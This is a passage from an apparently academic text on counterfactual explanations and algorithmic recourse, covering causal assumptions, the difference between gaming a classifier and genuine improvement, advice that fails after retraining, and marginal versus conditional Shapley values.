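Baron (2023), in *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, takes the causal view and asks whether counterfactual explanations identify the causes of a prediction. By Woodward's definition, an entry is a direct cause if some change to it would change the prediction while the other entries stay fixed. So if a counterfactual explanation shows that changing one entry would reverse the decision, that entry is a cause. If several entries have to change together, Baron treats them as a single variable and calls each of them part of a cause.

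Baron's definition of a part of a cause is too broad. In the model that returns its first input, changing both inputs together can change the output, so the second input would count as part of a cause even though it has no effect. We can exclude it by counting an input as a part only if the other changes alone would not change the output. A true nearest change usually meets this requirement already, because undoing an unnecessary change would give a list of inputs closer to the original.

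The greater difficulty is that an explanation can leave out other changes that could reverse the decision. Baron imagines an applicant, Sara, with an income of 60,000, savings of 20,000 and debts of 200,000. Another 4,000 of income would reverse the refusal, and so would another 4,000 of savings. Paying off the whole debt might reverse it too, but a search for the smallest changes could miss this. A dishonest bank could even choose a distance measure that always places a change of race further away than any other change, so that its explanations would all be true but never mention race.

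Baron therefore proposes giving people two lists: one of every cause and part of a cause, for those who want to understand or contest the decision, and one of changes that are practical to make. The complete list may take a great deal of computation to produce. Twenty entries form more than a million groups, each with many possible values, and Baron leaves open whether the computation is feasible.

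White and d'Avila Garcez think even a correct list of changed inputs explains little. In their example, Mr Jones learns that an income of $35,000 would have got him the loan. He doesn't learn whether the model ignored his income below that figure, or whether $34,000 would have been enough if he had also enrolled on an MBA. They compare giving only such a list to a physicist stating a few results without looking for the equation behind them. On their account, which also follows Woodward, an explanation needs both the changed inputs and an equation that shows how the prediction depends on them.

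The program CLEAR makes many altered copies of a person's file, runs the model on each and fits an equation to the results. In one example, a neural network estimates a 0.26 probability that a person earns more than $50,000. Changing the person's marital status to "married" in the file raises the network's estimate to 0.57, while CLEAR's equation gives 0.61. CLEAR reports this difference of 0.04 so users can judge how closely the equation follows the model.

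One reply is that the model is already an exact equation. However, nobody can read it. CLEAR's equation is easier to read but only approximately right, and only for files close to the original. Running the model on the changed input gives an exact answer about a single file. White and d'Avila Garcez admit that their equations may be too complicated for most customers, and suggest giving different users different amounts of detail. That seems reasonable, since someone who wants to know whether a typing error led to their loan being refused needs one run of the model and would learn nothing more from the equation.

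### What a true counterfactual about the model licenses

These counterfactuals are best suited to correcting typing errors. Suppose a clerk enters $58,000 as the salary of the applicant who earns $85,000. The score falls from 225,000 to 198,000 and the bank refuses the loan. Running the model with the correct salary shows that the mistake caused the refusal. The other entries really would have been the same without the mistake, because it didn't affect the applicant's savings.

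We can also check whether a model used an input. If two files differ only in one entry and get different predictions, the model used that entry. It is much harder to show that a model did not use an entry, because the entry may matter only for certain combinations of the others. We would have to test every combination or show from the function itself that the entry never matters. Tull and colleagues add that a trained deep network will typically have no input with exactly zero influence, so the practical question is usually how strong the influence is.

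Developers can use the same tests to find faults. The jump from 0.26 to 0.57 shows that the network's prediction for that person depends heavily on marital status, which a developer may find unacceptable. The jump doesn't show that the person would earn more after getting married.

*Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) gives an example in which acting on a counterfactual about the model would be absurd. A lender approves applicants based on their income and savings, and customers with more than $1,000,000 in savings rent a safety-deposit box. A model trained to predict the lender's decisions might learn that everyone with a box gets a loan. Changing the entry for the box would then change the model's prediction to approval. But an applicant who rented a box for this reason could still be refused, because the lender doesn't take boxes into account. Beckers argues that giving advice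 requires a causal model of the lender and its customers as well as the trained model.

Greater accuracy would not remove this need. Tull and colleagues imagine a model that gives a person's exact risk of a stroke, 15 per cent, from their age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index. We can change the entry for exercise, keep the others fixed and see how the prediction changes. But someone who really took up exercise might also lose weight, and the link between exercise and strokes in the data might be partly due to something else. So the model can be right about the risk of everyone in the data and still be wrong about how exercise would change this person's risk.

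## The assumption that features can be changed independently

If a bank finds that a different salary entry would have led to approval, and tells the applicant to earn that salary, it is relying on the independent-features assumption that the applicant can change one feature without any other feature changing as a result. Plečko and colleagues draw this assumption as a causal diagram with an arrow from each feature to the prediction and no arrows between features. The diagram is usually correct for the entries in a file, but it is often wrong for people's real salaries and savings, because a change in one can affect the other.

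### Two ways the assumption can hold

Karimi and colleagues point out that the assumption can hold either when no feature affects any other, or when features do affect one another but the person deliberately keeps the others fixed while changing one. Keeping them fixed can be absurd. In the loan example, an applicant who wanted to match a file with a salary of $100,000 and savings of $25,000 would have to get rid of the extra $7,500 they would save at that salary, which would only lower their score.

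In other cases, a feature can be kept constant, but doing so is expensive. If farmers move a rice paddy 100 metres uphill, the air may be about 1°C cooler, and they could keep the old temperature only by building something like a greenhouse. The usual distance measures leave out the cost of the greenhouse, because they add up changes in features and the temperature hasn't changed.

Karimi and colleagues' Proposition 3.1 covers what happens when nobody holds the rest fixed. Suppose a person makes exactly the changes in the nearest changed input. In general, they end up with that list of features if and only if the features they changed have no effects on the ones they left alone. To see why, write δᵢ for the change the person makes to feature *i*, and *g*ᵢ for the part of that feature's equation that depends on its causes. If background factors are additive, the three-step method gives

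$$x_i^{\text{SCF}} = \begin{cases} x_i + \delta_i & \text{if the person changes feature } i \\ x_i + g_i(\text{new causes}) - g_i(\text{old causes}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the changed features affect nothing else, every other feature has the same causes as before, so the two *g* terms cancel and the person arrives at the predicted list. If a changed feature does affect another one, the terms will usually differ and the person arrives at a different list. The terms can still cancel in some cases, such as when an equation has steps in it. For instance, if an employer's pension contribution goes up only at $90,000, a pay rise from $75,000 to $85,000 doesn't change it.

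An applicant who follows the advice may still be approved even if their features end up different from those the advice assumed. With a salary of $100,000 and savings of $32,500, our applicant would score 262,500, above the 225,000 needed. They would be approved, but would have had to earn $15,000 more than necessary.

Karimi and colleagues estimated this kind of waste on a German credit dataset. For one 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938, the nearest changed input was his file with his age raised by six years. When they accounted for how the features affect one another, they found that he could instead wait one year and ask for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period from 24 months to 22. Across 50 applicants, advice taken from the nearest input required on average 39 per cent more effort than advice that accounted for these effects with one type of model, and 65 per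 cent more with another. The second kind of advice could hardly have required more effort, since their search for the action requiring the least effort can also choose the one taken from the nearest input. The size of the difference depends on equations that they fitted by linear regression, not on what happened to real borrowers.

### Effects that hurt and effects that help

Plečko and colleagues give an example in which ignoring these effects can lead to a second refusal. A lender grants a cash loan if income minus spending is at least 1, in arbitrary units. The applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, so the difference is only 0.5. If income could rise on its own, a rise of 0.5 would be enough. But people who earn more usually spend more. Suppose that spending rises by α for each extra unit of income. After a rise of δ, the applicant qualifies if

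$$(1 + \delta) - (0.5 + \alpha\delta) \ge 1, \quad \text{which means} \quad \delta \ge \frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)} \quad \text{when } \alpha < 1$$

With α = 0, the required pay rise is still 0.5. If the applicant spends half of any extra income, they need a rise of 1, twice as much. Following the original advice would give them an income of 1.5 and spending of 0.75, and the lender would refuse them again. If α is 1 or more, no pay rise is enough, because spending grows at least as fast as income.

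In the salary and savings example, by contrast, the effect helped the applicant and cut the necessary pay rise from $25,000 to $10,000. One formula covers both cases. Suppose the model adds *w*₁ points for each unit of the feature a person changes and *w*₂ points for each unit of another feature, which itself rises by *b* for each unit of the changed one. Someone who is *G* points short then needs a rise of

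$$\frac{G}{w_1 + w_2 b}$$

as long as the bottom line is positive. It is 1 + 5 × 0.3 = 2.5 for the bank loan and 1 − α for the cash loan. The independent-features assumption sets *b* to zero. We can read *w*₁ and *w*₂ off the model, but *b* is a fact about the world, so the model alone can't tell us whether the advice asks too much or too little.

Sometimes *b* has no single value. Barocas and colleagues describe a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who waits for a raise improves on both, so a smaller increase in income than the lender stated may be enough. An applicant who moves to a better-paid job resets their length of employment, so even the full increase may not be enough. An arrow from income to length of employment could not describe this, because the effect depends on how the applicant gets the extra income, so the diagram would have to include the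 applicant's actions. Karimi and colleagues acknowledge that one action can change several features at once, and leave such cases to later work.

### What else the advice takes for granted

Barocas and colleagues list four assumptions behind this kind of advice. One, which the example of the new job violates, is that each recommended change corresponds to a clear action. Another is that the training data are enough to compare changes in different features. In one lender's data, a year in the same job might count as much as $5,000 of income, and in another's as much as $10,000. The two lenders could then give the same applicant different advice, and neither figure reflects which change the applicant would find harder.

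Lenders also assume they can advise on credit without considering the rest of a person's life. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance is unlikely to turn it down because a lender recommended staying longer in the current one.

The remaining assumption is that the model is stable, monotonic and limited to two outcomes. Lenders routinely retrain their models, so advice can go out of date while the applicant is following it. Wachter and colleagues have argued that the law should make lenders honour it anyway. A model is monotonic if moving further in the recommended direction never hurts the applicant's chances. A model that favours people with two to four years in their job over people with five or more is not monotonic, and an applicant could overshoot the favoured range. Loans can also have more than two outcomes because interest rates vary, and a borrower who wants a loan only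 at a low rate learns little from being told how to get one at a high rate.

An explanation that names only the entries to change can also mislead. An applicant told to raise her income and reduce her debt may change careers to do so, not knowing that length of employment also counts and that the lender's calculation held it fixed. To give better advice, the lender would need to know about her health, family and plans, and Barocas and colleagues call collecting all this a "privacy disaster".

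### Why a typical input is not enough

Many researchers have tried to make the advice realistic by requiring the changed input to be plausible, meaning that it resembles real people's data. This would rule out the student with a grade-point average of −1.6, but it doesn't make the advice causally correct. Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019), in *Preserving Causal Constraints in Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers*, give the example of advice to get a master's degree with no change in age. The changed input is plausible because plenty of people of the applicant's age may have the degree, but the applicant can't get one without growing older. An input that makes the applicant three years younger can be just as plausible, although the applicant can't follow that advice either.

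A list of feature values can be plausible even if the applicant has no way to reach it. Karimi and colleagues note that the data may well contain someone just like the applicant but with a higher credit score, but that nobody can directly set their own score. Plausibility also doesn't distinguish causes from effects. People with more savings tend to earn more, so a search for typical lists will tend to raise the salary along with the savings, even if the extra savings would be a gift.

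Mahajan and colleagues tested a method that steers its search towards likely inputs. They checked whether its suggestions obeyed simple causal rules, such as that age can't fall and that more education takes time. The method scored about 40 per cent on an income dataset and a grape-growing dataset, and zero on a small simulated one. However, they had selected the income data so that high earners tended to be younger than low earners, which makes any method that follows the data more likely to suggest making people younger. The test shows that favouring likely inputs can still produce many suggestions that break causal rules, but it doesn't show how common this is on ordinary data.

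### Repairs with partial causal knowledge

Mahajan and colleagues propose a different distance measure. If a feature has known causes, they measure how far it is from the value those causes predict, instead of from its original value. When the causal equations are unknown, a few rules can stand in for them, or people can label suggested changes as possible or impossible. With 100 labels, nearly 80 per cent of the suggestions obeyed the rule about age. *PAR* (2026) enforces such rules strictly by preventing its program from generating a list that breaks them, though this guarantees only that the advice obeys the rules someone wrote down.

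Karimi and colleagues object that the new distance measure has no step for working out an individual's background factors. At a salary of $85,000, the measure pulls our applicant towards the average savings of $25,500 instead of the $28,000 they would have. It also penalises direct changes to a feature that has causes. Someone who builds up savings by spending less moves away from the predicted value, so the search will tend to avoid recommending this.

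In their later paper on unknown equations, Karimi and colleagues assume that we know the causal diagram and that no hidden factor affects two features at once. They simulated people from known equations, estimated the effects from data with each method, and used the true equations to check whether that method's advice worked. The last two rows of the table show the methods they propose.

| How the method estimates effects | Linear equations | Curved equations | Non-additive background factors |
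|---|---|---|---|
| One straight-line fit | 100% | 54% | 98% |
| One flexible curve | 90% | 91% | 70% |
| Average over many possible curves | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Average effect on similar people | 89% | 98% | 100% |

The differences were larger in a simulation of loan applicants with seven features. When the lender used a simple linear model, advice from the straight-line fit worked for 19 per cent of applicants and advice from the flexible curve for 41 per cent. Averaging over many curves raised this to 100 per cent, and advice based on similar people worked for 94 per cent. One likely reason is that advice from the single fits only just reaches the estimated cut-off, so a small error can lead to a refusal, while the other two methods leave a margin. The margin requires applicants to change more. The average change was about 15 per cent of a feature's range with the single fits, 18 per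 cent with the average over curves, and 24 per cent with similar people.

Several causal diagrams can fit the data equally well. In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for actions that succeed under all of them. In their mortgage example, the data cannot show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The easiest action under either diagram fails under the other, but a slightly harder one, which sets both savings and debt, works under both.

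Such an action may not exist, so they also try requiring success under only a certain share of the diagrams. In a simulation with 20 features and 1,000 people, relaxing the requirement raised the number who received advice from 341 to 436, but the number for whom the advice worked fell from 251 to 184. The success rate of the advice therefore dropped from about 74 to 42 per cent. Under the looser requirement, a search for the easiest action may select one that fails under the true diagram. I would prefer the strict version for anything a bank tells its customers, although about a quarter of the advice failed even then.

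*Decomposing Counterfactual Explanations for Consequential Decision Making* (Pawelczyk, Tiyavorabun and Kasneci, 2022) presents DEAR, a method that doesn't need a diagram. DEAR trains a neural network to compress each person's features into a chosen feature, such as salary, and a code for whatever is unrelated to it. A second network rebuilds all the features from these two parts. DEAR then changes the chosen feature, keeps the code fixed and rebuilds the rest, so the other features shift as they usually do in the data. The total change has a direct part, which the person has to bring about, and an indirect part, which follows from it.

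On data about income, reoffending and credit, DEAR found a list that reversed the prediction for everyone tested. Its lists required up to about half as much change as those from other methods that aim for plausible inputs. Two of those methods succeeded for fewer than 40 per cent of people in one of the tests, probably because they ran out of typical inputs before reaching one that the model would approve. These results cover only the model's predictions for the rebuilt lists. Pawelczyk and colleagues did not test whether people who changed the chosen feature would end up with those lists, and they warn against mistaking DEAR's output for causal advice.

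In the loan example, if we choose salary, the code can stand in for the background factor U, and DEAR could correctly predict savings of $28,000 at a salary of $85,000. If we choose savings, the rebuilt list will have a higher salary too. In Karimi and colleagues' simulated data, each extra dollar of savings goes with roughly $3.10 more salary, so DEAR would put the extra savings needed at about $3,100. The applicant needs $5,000, because saving more doesn't raise their salary. Knowing which choice is safe requires the causal knowledge that DEAR was meant to replace.

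### Explaining a decision without giving advice

A bank that only wants to explain its decision does not need these repairs, because the explanations that Wachter and colleagues proposed describe only the model. In the cash-loan example, the model would have approved an application with an income entry of 1.5 and a spending entry of 0.5, whatever the value of α.

When the bank is checking for a typing error, holding the other entries fixed is the only correct choice. Suppose the applicant earned 1.5 and a clerk typed 1. With α = 0.5, a method that raised spending along with income would report that the income had to be 2, which would hide the fact that the typing error caused the refusal.

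*Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) illustrates the difference with a student who fails a multiple-choice test after getting five out of ten questions right. The student would have passed by answering A to question 3 and B to question 6. This explains the result but helps little with a retake next week, for which the student would do better to study derivatives and integrals.

Someone who wants to contest a decision may also need to hear about the features that are hardest to change. Barocas and colleagues warn that a search for easy changes could conceal that a decision depended largely on race. Better estimates of which features are easy to change would not solve this problem and could make it worse.

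*Position* (2026) argues that counterfactual explanations should respect the causal structure of the world. It criticises the statement "If your education level were higher, your loan would be approved" because getting a degree also affects a person's age and later salary. This makes the statement incomplete as advice, but it is still a true account of the decision if the model would have approved the same file with only the education entry changed. Changing the salary entry as well would make it impossible to tell which change had made the difference.

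Karimi and colleagues accept that these explanations are useful for auditing models and finding mistakes in people's records. They suggest calling the explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual", since they leave out the effects of one feature on another. A fuller statement would probably help more than a new name. The lender could write that its model would have approved an income entry of 1.5 with the spending entry still at 0.5, and add that a real pay rise might also change spending.

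## Changing the prediction and changing the outcome it predicts

In the loan example, the bank would have approved the applicant if the applicant had really earned $85,000. This counterfactual about the world is about the bank's prediction, not about whether the applicant would have repaid the loan. Anyone who bases advice on such counterfactuals therefore has to choose whether to recommend actions that would change the prediction or actions that would change the outcome.

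In an example from König and colleagues, a company uses a model to screen applicants for a software job. Successful applicants in the past often had either a master's degree in software engineering or a lot of activity on GitHub, so the model learned to look for both. A rejected applicant could take the degree, which would teach them a good deal about software. They could also make more commits, which are saved changes to code that count as GitHub activity. Commits are normally a by-product of skill, but some tools generate them automatically every day without the applicant learning anything.

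The degree is a cause of skill, and GitHub activity is an effect of it. Both help to predict skill, just as a vaccination record and a cough both help to predict an infection, but only changing a cause can change the outcome.

### Three kinds of advice

König and colleagues compare three methods of giving advice. Each looks for the change that costs the applicant least while meeting a condition:

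| Method | What it looks for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | the cheapest changed input $x'$ | $\hat{Y}(x') = 1$ |
| Causal recourse | the cheapest action $a$ | $P(\hat{Y}(X^{\text{post}}) = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t$ |
| Improvement-focused recourse | the cheapest action $a$ | $P(Y^{\text{post}} = 1 \mid x, do(a)) \ge t$ |

Here *x* is the applicant's current list of features. Ŷ is the prediction and Y is the outcome. Each equals 1 if it is favourable. The label "post" marks the applicant's features and outcome after the action, and *t* is the probability of success that the adviser requires.

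The advice to earn $85,000 was causal recourse, which takes account of how the features affect one another. Improvement-focused recourse also requires knowing how the features affect the outcome, so the causal diagram must include the outcome. The condition for improvement-focused recourse does not involve the model's prediction.

That condition is hard to check because nobody knows whether a refused applicant is already qualified. The method introduced in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* works out the background factors twice, once assuming the applicant is qualified and once assuming they are not, then weights the two results by the estimated probability of each assumption. If only the causal diagram is available, the method uses the average effect for similar people instead.

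### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes the prediction without changing the outcome, while improvement changes the outcome. Generating commits is gaming, and so is opening dummy credit card accounts to raise a credit score, an example from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). The feature that people manipulate need not be an effect of the outcome. *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2021) describes an insurer whose model uses whether the customer drives a minivan. Defensive drivers tend to choose minivans, but buying one does not make a reckless driver more careful.

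It can be hard to tell whether an action improves the outcome or only changes the prediction. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, ask whether rewarding employees for punctuality makes them more productive. If it does, arriving on time is improvement, and if it doesn't, employees are only gaming the reward. They prove that successfully encouraging improvement requires solving a causal problem of this sort.

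*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* tested all three methods on simulated applicants for a programming job. Counterfactual explanations and causal recourse recommended changes to applicants' GitHub profiles. The model then accepted everyone who made the changes, but practically none of them had become qualified. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or more experience, and at least 93 per cent of those who did so became qualified. It also took far more effort, about a hundred times as much as causal recourse when the required probability of success was 95 per cent, though that figure depends on the effort values the researchers assigned to each action.

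Advice aimed at changing the prediction can fail to change the outcome even when gaming is impossible. In another of the simulations, every feature caused the outcome, but fewer than half of the people who followed causal recourse achieved the favourable outcome, because the advice took them only just past the model's 50 per cent cut-off.

Someone who improves also wants the model to notice. Suppose that the model's scores remain accurate on average for people who have followed the advice, so that their average score equals γ, the share of them who are now qualified. If the cut-off is *c*, those whom the model refuses score at most *c*, and those whom it accepts score at most 1. If it accepts a share η, then γ can be no more than η + (1 − η)*c*, and rearranging gives

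$$\eta \ge \frac{\gamma - c}{1 - c}$$

With γ = 0.95 and *c* = 0.5, the model accepts at least 90 per cent. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* proves that an ideal model's scores stay accurate on average if the advice changes only causes of the outcome, no hidden factor affects more than one variable, and the original data included people like those who have followed the advice. There is no such result for advice that changes effects of the outcome.

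### How advice can defeat itself

When a company retrains its model, some of the new records will come from people who followed its advice. Suppose the software company accepts anyone with at least a 50 per cent chance of being qualified. Among past applicants with no degree and 200 commits, 52 per cent were qualified, so the model accepts people with this profile. Among those with no degree and few commits, only 20 per cent were qualified, so it refuses them. The following can then happen:

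1. The company tells the refused applicants that 200 commits would have been enough.
2. Many of them install a tool that makes the commits, reapply and get in. Their skills are the same as before, so still only 20 per cent of them are qualified.
3. The company finds out who can do the job and adds the new records to its training data. If one in ten people with 200 commits is now a newcomer, the qualified share for that profile is 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 20 = 48.8 per cent.
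4. The retrained model refuses everyone with no degree and 200 commits.

The next applicants who follow the advice will not benefit from it, and self-taught programmers who made their 200 commits through real work will also be refused.

A few newcomers were enough to cause this because the advice that requires the least change moves people just past the cut-off, where those already accepted are only slightly more likely to be qualified than the rule requires. People who change only effects of the outcome keep their original chance of being qualified, which is below the cut-off, so they lower the average.

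*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* gives an example in which a hospital admits visitors without a Covid test if a model predicts that they are not infected. In the simulated population, 91 per cent of vaccinated people and 9 per cent of unvaccinated people are free of Covid, and symptoms match infection in 95 per cent of cases. The model admits everyone without symptoms, so the advice that takes a refused visitor the least effort is to suppress the symptoms with cough drops. For the visitors who do this, the model's accuracy falls from about 95 per cent to about 5 per cent.

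After retraining on equal amounts of old and new data, the model refuses everyone who is unvaccinated, with or without symptoms. The example's equations imply that about 13 per cent of the visitors who took cough drops had been vaccinated, so the other 87 per cent would no longer get in. The model also refuses unvaccinated people who never had symptoms, although about 65 per cent of them are free of Covid.

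### When advice survives retraining

König and colleagues call advice performatively valid if people who follow it and would be accepted by the original model would also be accepted by the best possible retrained model, however much of the new data comes from people who followed the advice. They prove that if no hidden factor affects two variables at once, advice can be invalid for only two reasons. It may tell people to change effects of the outcome, as in the examples so far. Or those effects may influence who gets advice and what it recommends, which can make the advice invalid even when it tells people to change a cause of the outcome.

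They show the latter with another version of the hiring example. Whether someone is qualified depends on their degree and on their autonomy, an unobserved trait spread evenly between 0 and 1. People with a degree are qualified if their autonomy is above 0.45, and people without one are qualified if it is above 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, but people without a degree are active only if they are qualified. The model accepts all degree holders, because 55 per cent of them are qualified, and refuses only people who have neither a degree nor GitHub activity.

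Everyone it refuses must therefore have an autonomy of 0.55 or less. If they all take a degree, only the 18 per cent with an autonomy between 0.45 and 0.55 become qualified. Once the people it refused make up a fifth of all degree holders, the qualified share of degree holders falls to about 48 per cent, and the retrained model refuses them all.

Taking a degree isn't gaming, since it does make some people qualified, but it would seldom help the applicants who lacked GitHub activity. An adviser who relied on the average for the whole population would have expected 55 per cent of them to be qualified, while one who worked out these applicants' own chances would have found the figure was 18 per cent and recommended something else.

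Advice that changes only causes is safe if either of two further assumptions holds. Either the background factors behind the outcome and its effects take new values before the person reapplies, or these factors stay the same and the features reveal the same combination of them before and after the action. The features do so, for example, when the equations are linear and the background factors are added as separate terms.

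Neither assumption makes advice about effects reliable. König and colleagues imagine a closed psychiatric ward that decides each day whether a patient may go out, based on a general risk score and a short mood examination. The background factors are new every day. If refused patients learn to give better answers, the answers become less informative and the retrained model relies more on the general score. Patients who improved their answers but have an unfavourable general score are then refused again.

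To see how often this happens, König and colleagues simulated people who followed each kind of advice, then retrained the model on data in which a third of the people were these followers. Five of the six settings used invented equations, and the sixth used equations fitted to real data on college grades. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of followers whom the model accepted. For causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse, it shows the versions that work out each person's background factors.

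| Setting | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, added background factors | −94 | −93 | 0 |
| Linear, multiplied background factors | −85 | −85 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, added background factors | −88 | −87 | 0 |
| Nonlinear, multiplied background factors | −1 | −16 | 0 |
| Cubic | −98 | −98 | 0 |
| College grades | −81 | −81 | 0 |

The proofs cover improvement-focused recourse only in the linear settings and the college-grades setting, so its results in the other three are better than the proofs guarantee. In the fourth setting, advice about effects lowered followers' chances of a favourable outcome, as estimated from the new data, but rarely by enough for those chances to fall below the cut-off.

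The drops of 80 points or more illustrate what can happen when gaming is easy and everyone does it. Effects were deliberately made easier to change than causes, and every refused person was assumed to follow the advice, so the results can't be used to estimate how common this is.

### Retraining again and again

A company that retrains once will probably do so again, and people will respond to each new version. Avasarala and colleagues study this loop for models that add up weighted features. In the simplest case, there is one feature with weight *w*, and raising it by *a* adds *wa* points to the score. If the effort costs *ca*²/κ, where κ is larger when people can change more easily, the best choice is

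$$a = \frac{\kappa w}{2c}$$

Doubling a feature's weight doubles people's response. A model that relies heavily on a feature therefore causes a large shift in the data, which may change the weight when the model is retrained. The full version includes each action's effects on other features and on the outcome. Avasarala and colleagues look for a stable model, one that would stay the same if it were retrained after people responded to it. They prove that retraining will approach such a model if κ is small enough.

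They tested this on two data sets. One contains simulated loan applicants with seven features, based on equations from Karimi and colleagues. The other contains records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed from 23 variables to six. With full retraining on the loan data, the weights settled quickly for small values of κ but never settled at 5, 10 or 15. On the Taiwanese data, the weights settled within a few rounds at every value tested. Small adjustments in each round, instead of full retraining, led to steady progress on both data sets. The proof guarantees stability only for κ below about 10⁻⁸, so it helps little in predicting these results.

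Once people had responded, a model trained only on the original data made larger errors than the stable one, and the gap grew with κ. This is good evidence that a company should allow for the effects of its own advice. The paper also concludes that taking account of causes reduces the incentive to game, but this has less support because the experiments measured prediction errors and which features people changed, not how much of the change was gaming.

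Both data sets also lack real outcomes. For the Taiwanese clients, the researchers replaced the record of who defaulted with another model's estimate of the probability of default. In the loan data, the outcome is a score calculated from the loan's amount and duration and the applicant's income and savings. Changing any of these four features generally changes the outcome, so there is little opportunity for gaming.

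### Whether applicants owe the lender an improvement

An applicant might object that they want the loan, and that the accuracy of the lender's predictions is the lender's concern. They might also ask why an adviser should recommend something that takes years if cough drops or a few hundred automatic commits are enough to change the prediction.

*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* replies that advice on gaming a model is of little use without a guarantee, since the model may change before the applicant has finished following it. But a lender that guaranteed such advice would be making "a binding commitment to misclassification". Advice that helps the applicant actually improve needs no such guarantee, because any accurate model will tend to reflect the improvement.

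This reply is stronger for applicants as a group than for any one of them. One person's commits barely affect the training data, and someone who reapplies next week will probably face the same model. The retraining data also has to include people who followed the advice. When the researchers retrained a more detailed Covid model on the original data alone, the new versions still accepted at least 99 per cent of people who had followed a counterfactual explanation or individual causal recourse, though almost none of them had reduced their risk. Gaming can therefore benefit people who act early and disadvantage those who come later.

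The reply also assumes that the refusal was correct. In the simpler Covid example, about 5 per cent of the refused visitors were not infected, and taking cough drops corrected the model's prediction about them. Similarly, a skilled programmer whose work is all private could publish some of it on GitHub. This would change the prediction without changing the programmer's skill, but it would mislead nobody. Improvement-focused recourse would never include this step, because publishing code does not cause skill. I think an adviser should be free to recommend actions that reveal a qualification the applicant already has.

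The case for improvement is stronger for unqualified applicants, at least in lending, because someone who games their way into a loan they can't repay will usually end up worse off. The case is weaker when the model's own task is objectionable, and *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* accepts that gaming may then be justified.

A lender that recommends only improvements also hides that its model can be gamed, which an auditor or an applicant contesting the decision may need to know. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) suggest giving a full explanation of the model on request, while guaranteeing only the advice that leads to improvement. The lender could instead build a model that uses only causes of the outcome, so that the explanation and the advice would largely agree. But effects of the outcome, such as symptoms, are often among the best predictors, and leaving them out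 could make the model much less accurate.

Even real improvement may not be enough when places are limited. If a university has room for 40 of its 100 applicants, its cut-off rises as the refused applicants improve, although the model that scores them stays the same. Jabbari (2026), in *Algorithmic Recourse Under Competition*, simulated this with four real data sets and two synthetic ones. People who worked to reach the old cut-off, as advised, were hardly more likely to get in than if they had done nothing. *Reinforcement Learning for Durable Algorithmic Recourse* (2025) also treats competition as a reason why advice that takes effort to follow can fail, and trains a program to give recommendations that stay valid for a set period.

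Higher targets helped in Jabbari's simulations, but they also required more effort, and some people who met them were still refused. Advising some applicants not to try was therefore useful. In one of the simulated data sets, it cut average effort by about a third, while the share of previously refused applicants who were accepted fell only from 14.4 to 13.9 per cent.

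## True to the model or true to the data: the dispute over Shapley values

Counterfactual explanations and recourse describe what would have to change to get a different decision. Another common kind of explanation gives each feature a share of the credit for a prediction, without recommending any change. Most programs calculate these shares with the Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee's program SHAP popularized the rule for explaining trained models in 2017.

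To find a member's share, we let the members join the team one at a time and note how much the earnings rise when this member joins. We then average that rise over every possible order of joining. For a model, the features are the members and the prediction is what they earn:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d!} \sum_{R} \big[\, v(S_R \cup \{i\}) - v(S_R) \,\big]$$

Here *d* is the number of features, *R* is an order in which the features join, *S*_R is the set of features that join before feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when we know only the features in *S*. The shares add up to the difference between this person's prediction and the average prediction.

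The difficulty is that a model needs every entry. The bank's model in the loan example cannot score an applicant who has a salary but no figure for savings, so we have to fill in the savings from other people's files and average the results. There are two ways to do it:

$$\text{Marginal:} \quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$
$$\text{Conditional:} \quad v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

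We write *x*_S for the known entries and *X*_S̄ for the missing ones. If we know only that the salary is $75,000, marginal averaging fills in savings values from all applicants, while conditional averaging uses only values from applicants who earn $75,000. The two methods give the same result when the features are independent.

Janzing and colleagues compare them on a model that returns its first input, *f* = *x*₁, with data in which the two inputs are always equal. Both are 0 for half the people and 1 for the other half. For someone whose inputs are (1, 1), the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 1/2, so the difference of 1/2 is divided between the two inputs.

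| Known features | *v*, marginal | *v*, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| *x*₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only where we know *x*₂ alone. Marginal averaging then sets *x*₁ to 0 or 1 with equal probability, while conditional averaging sets it to 1, because everyone whose *x*₂ is 1 also has an *x*₁ of 1. So when *x*₂ joins first, it adds 0 under marginal averaging and 1/2 under conditional averaging. When it joins second, it adds 0 under both. Its share is the mean of these two contributions, which is 0 under marginal averaging and 1/4 under conditional averaging. *x*₁ gets the remaining 1/2 or 1/4.

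### Inconsistent names

Researchers also call marginal averaging "interventional" or "off-manifold", and conditional averaging "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs where real data lie. "Interventional" is the term most likely to confuse, because Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) use it in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* both for marginal averaging and for a different method that follows causal relationships among real-world features.

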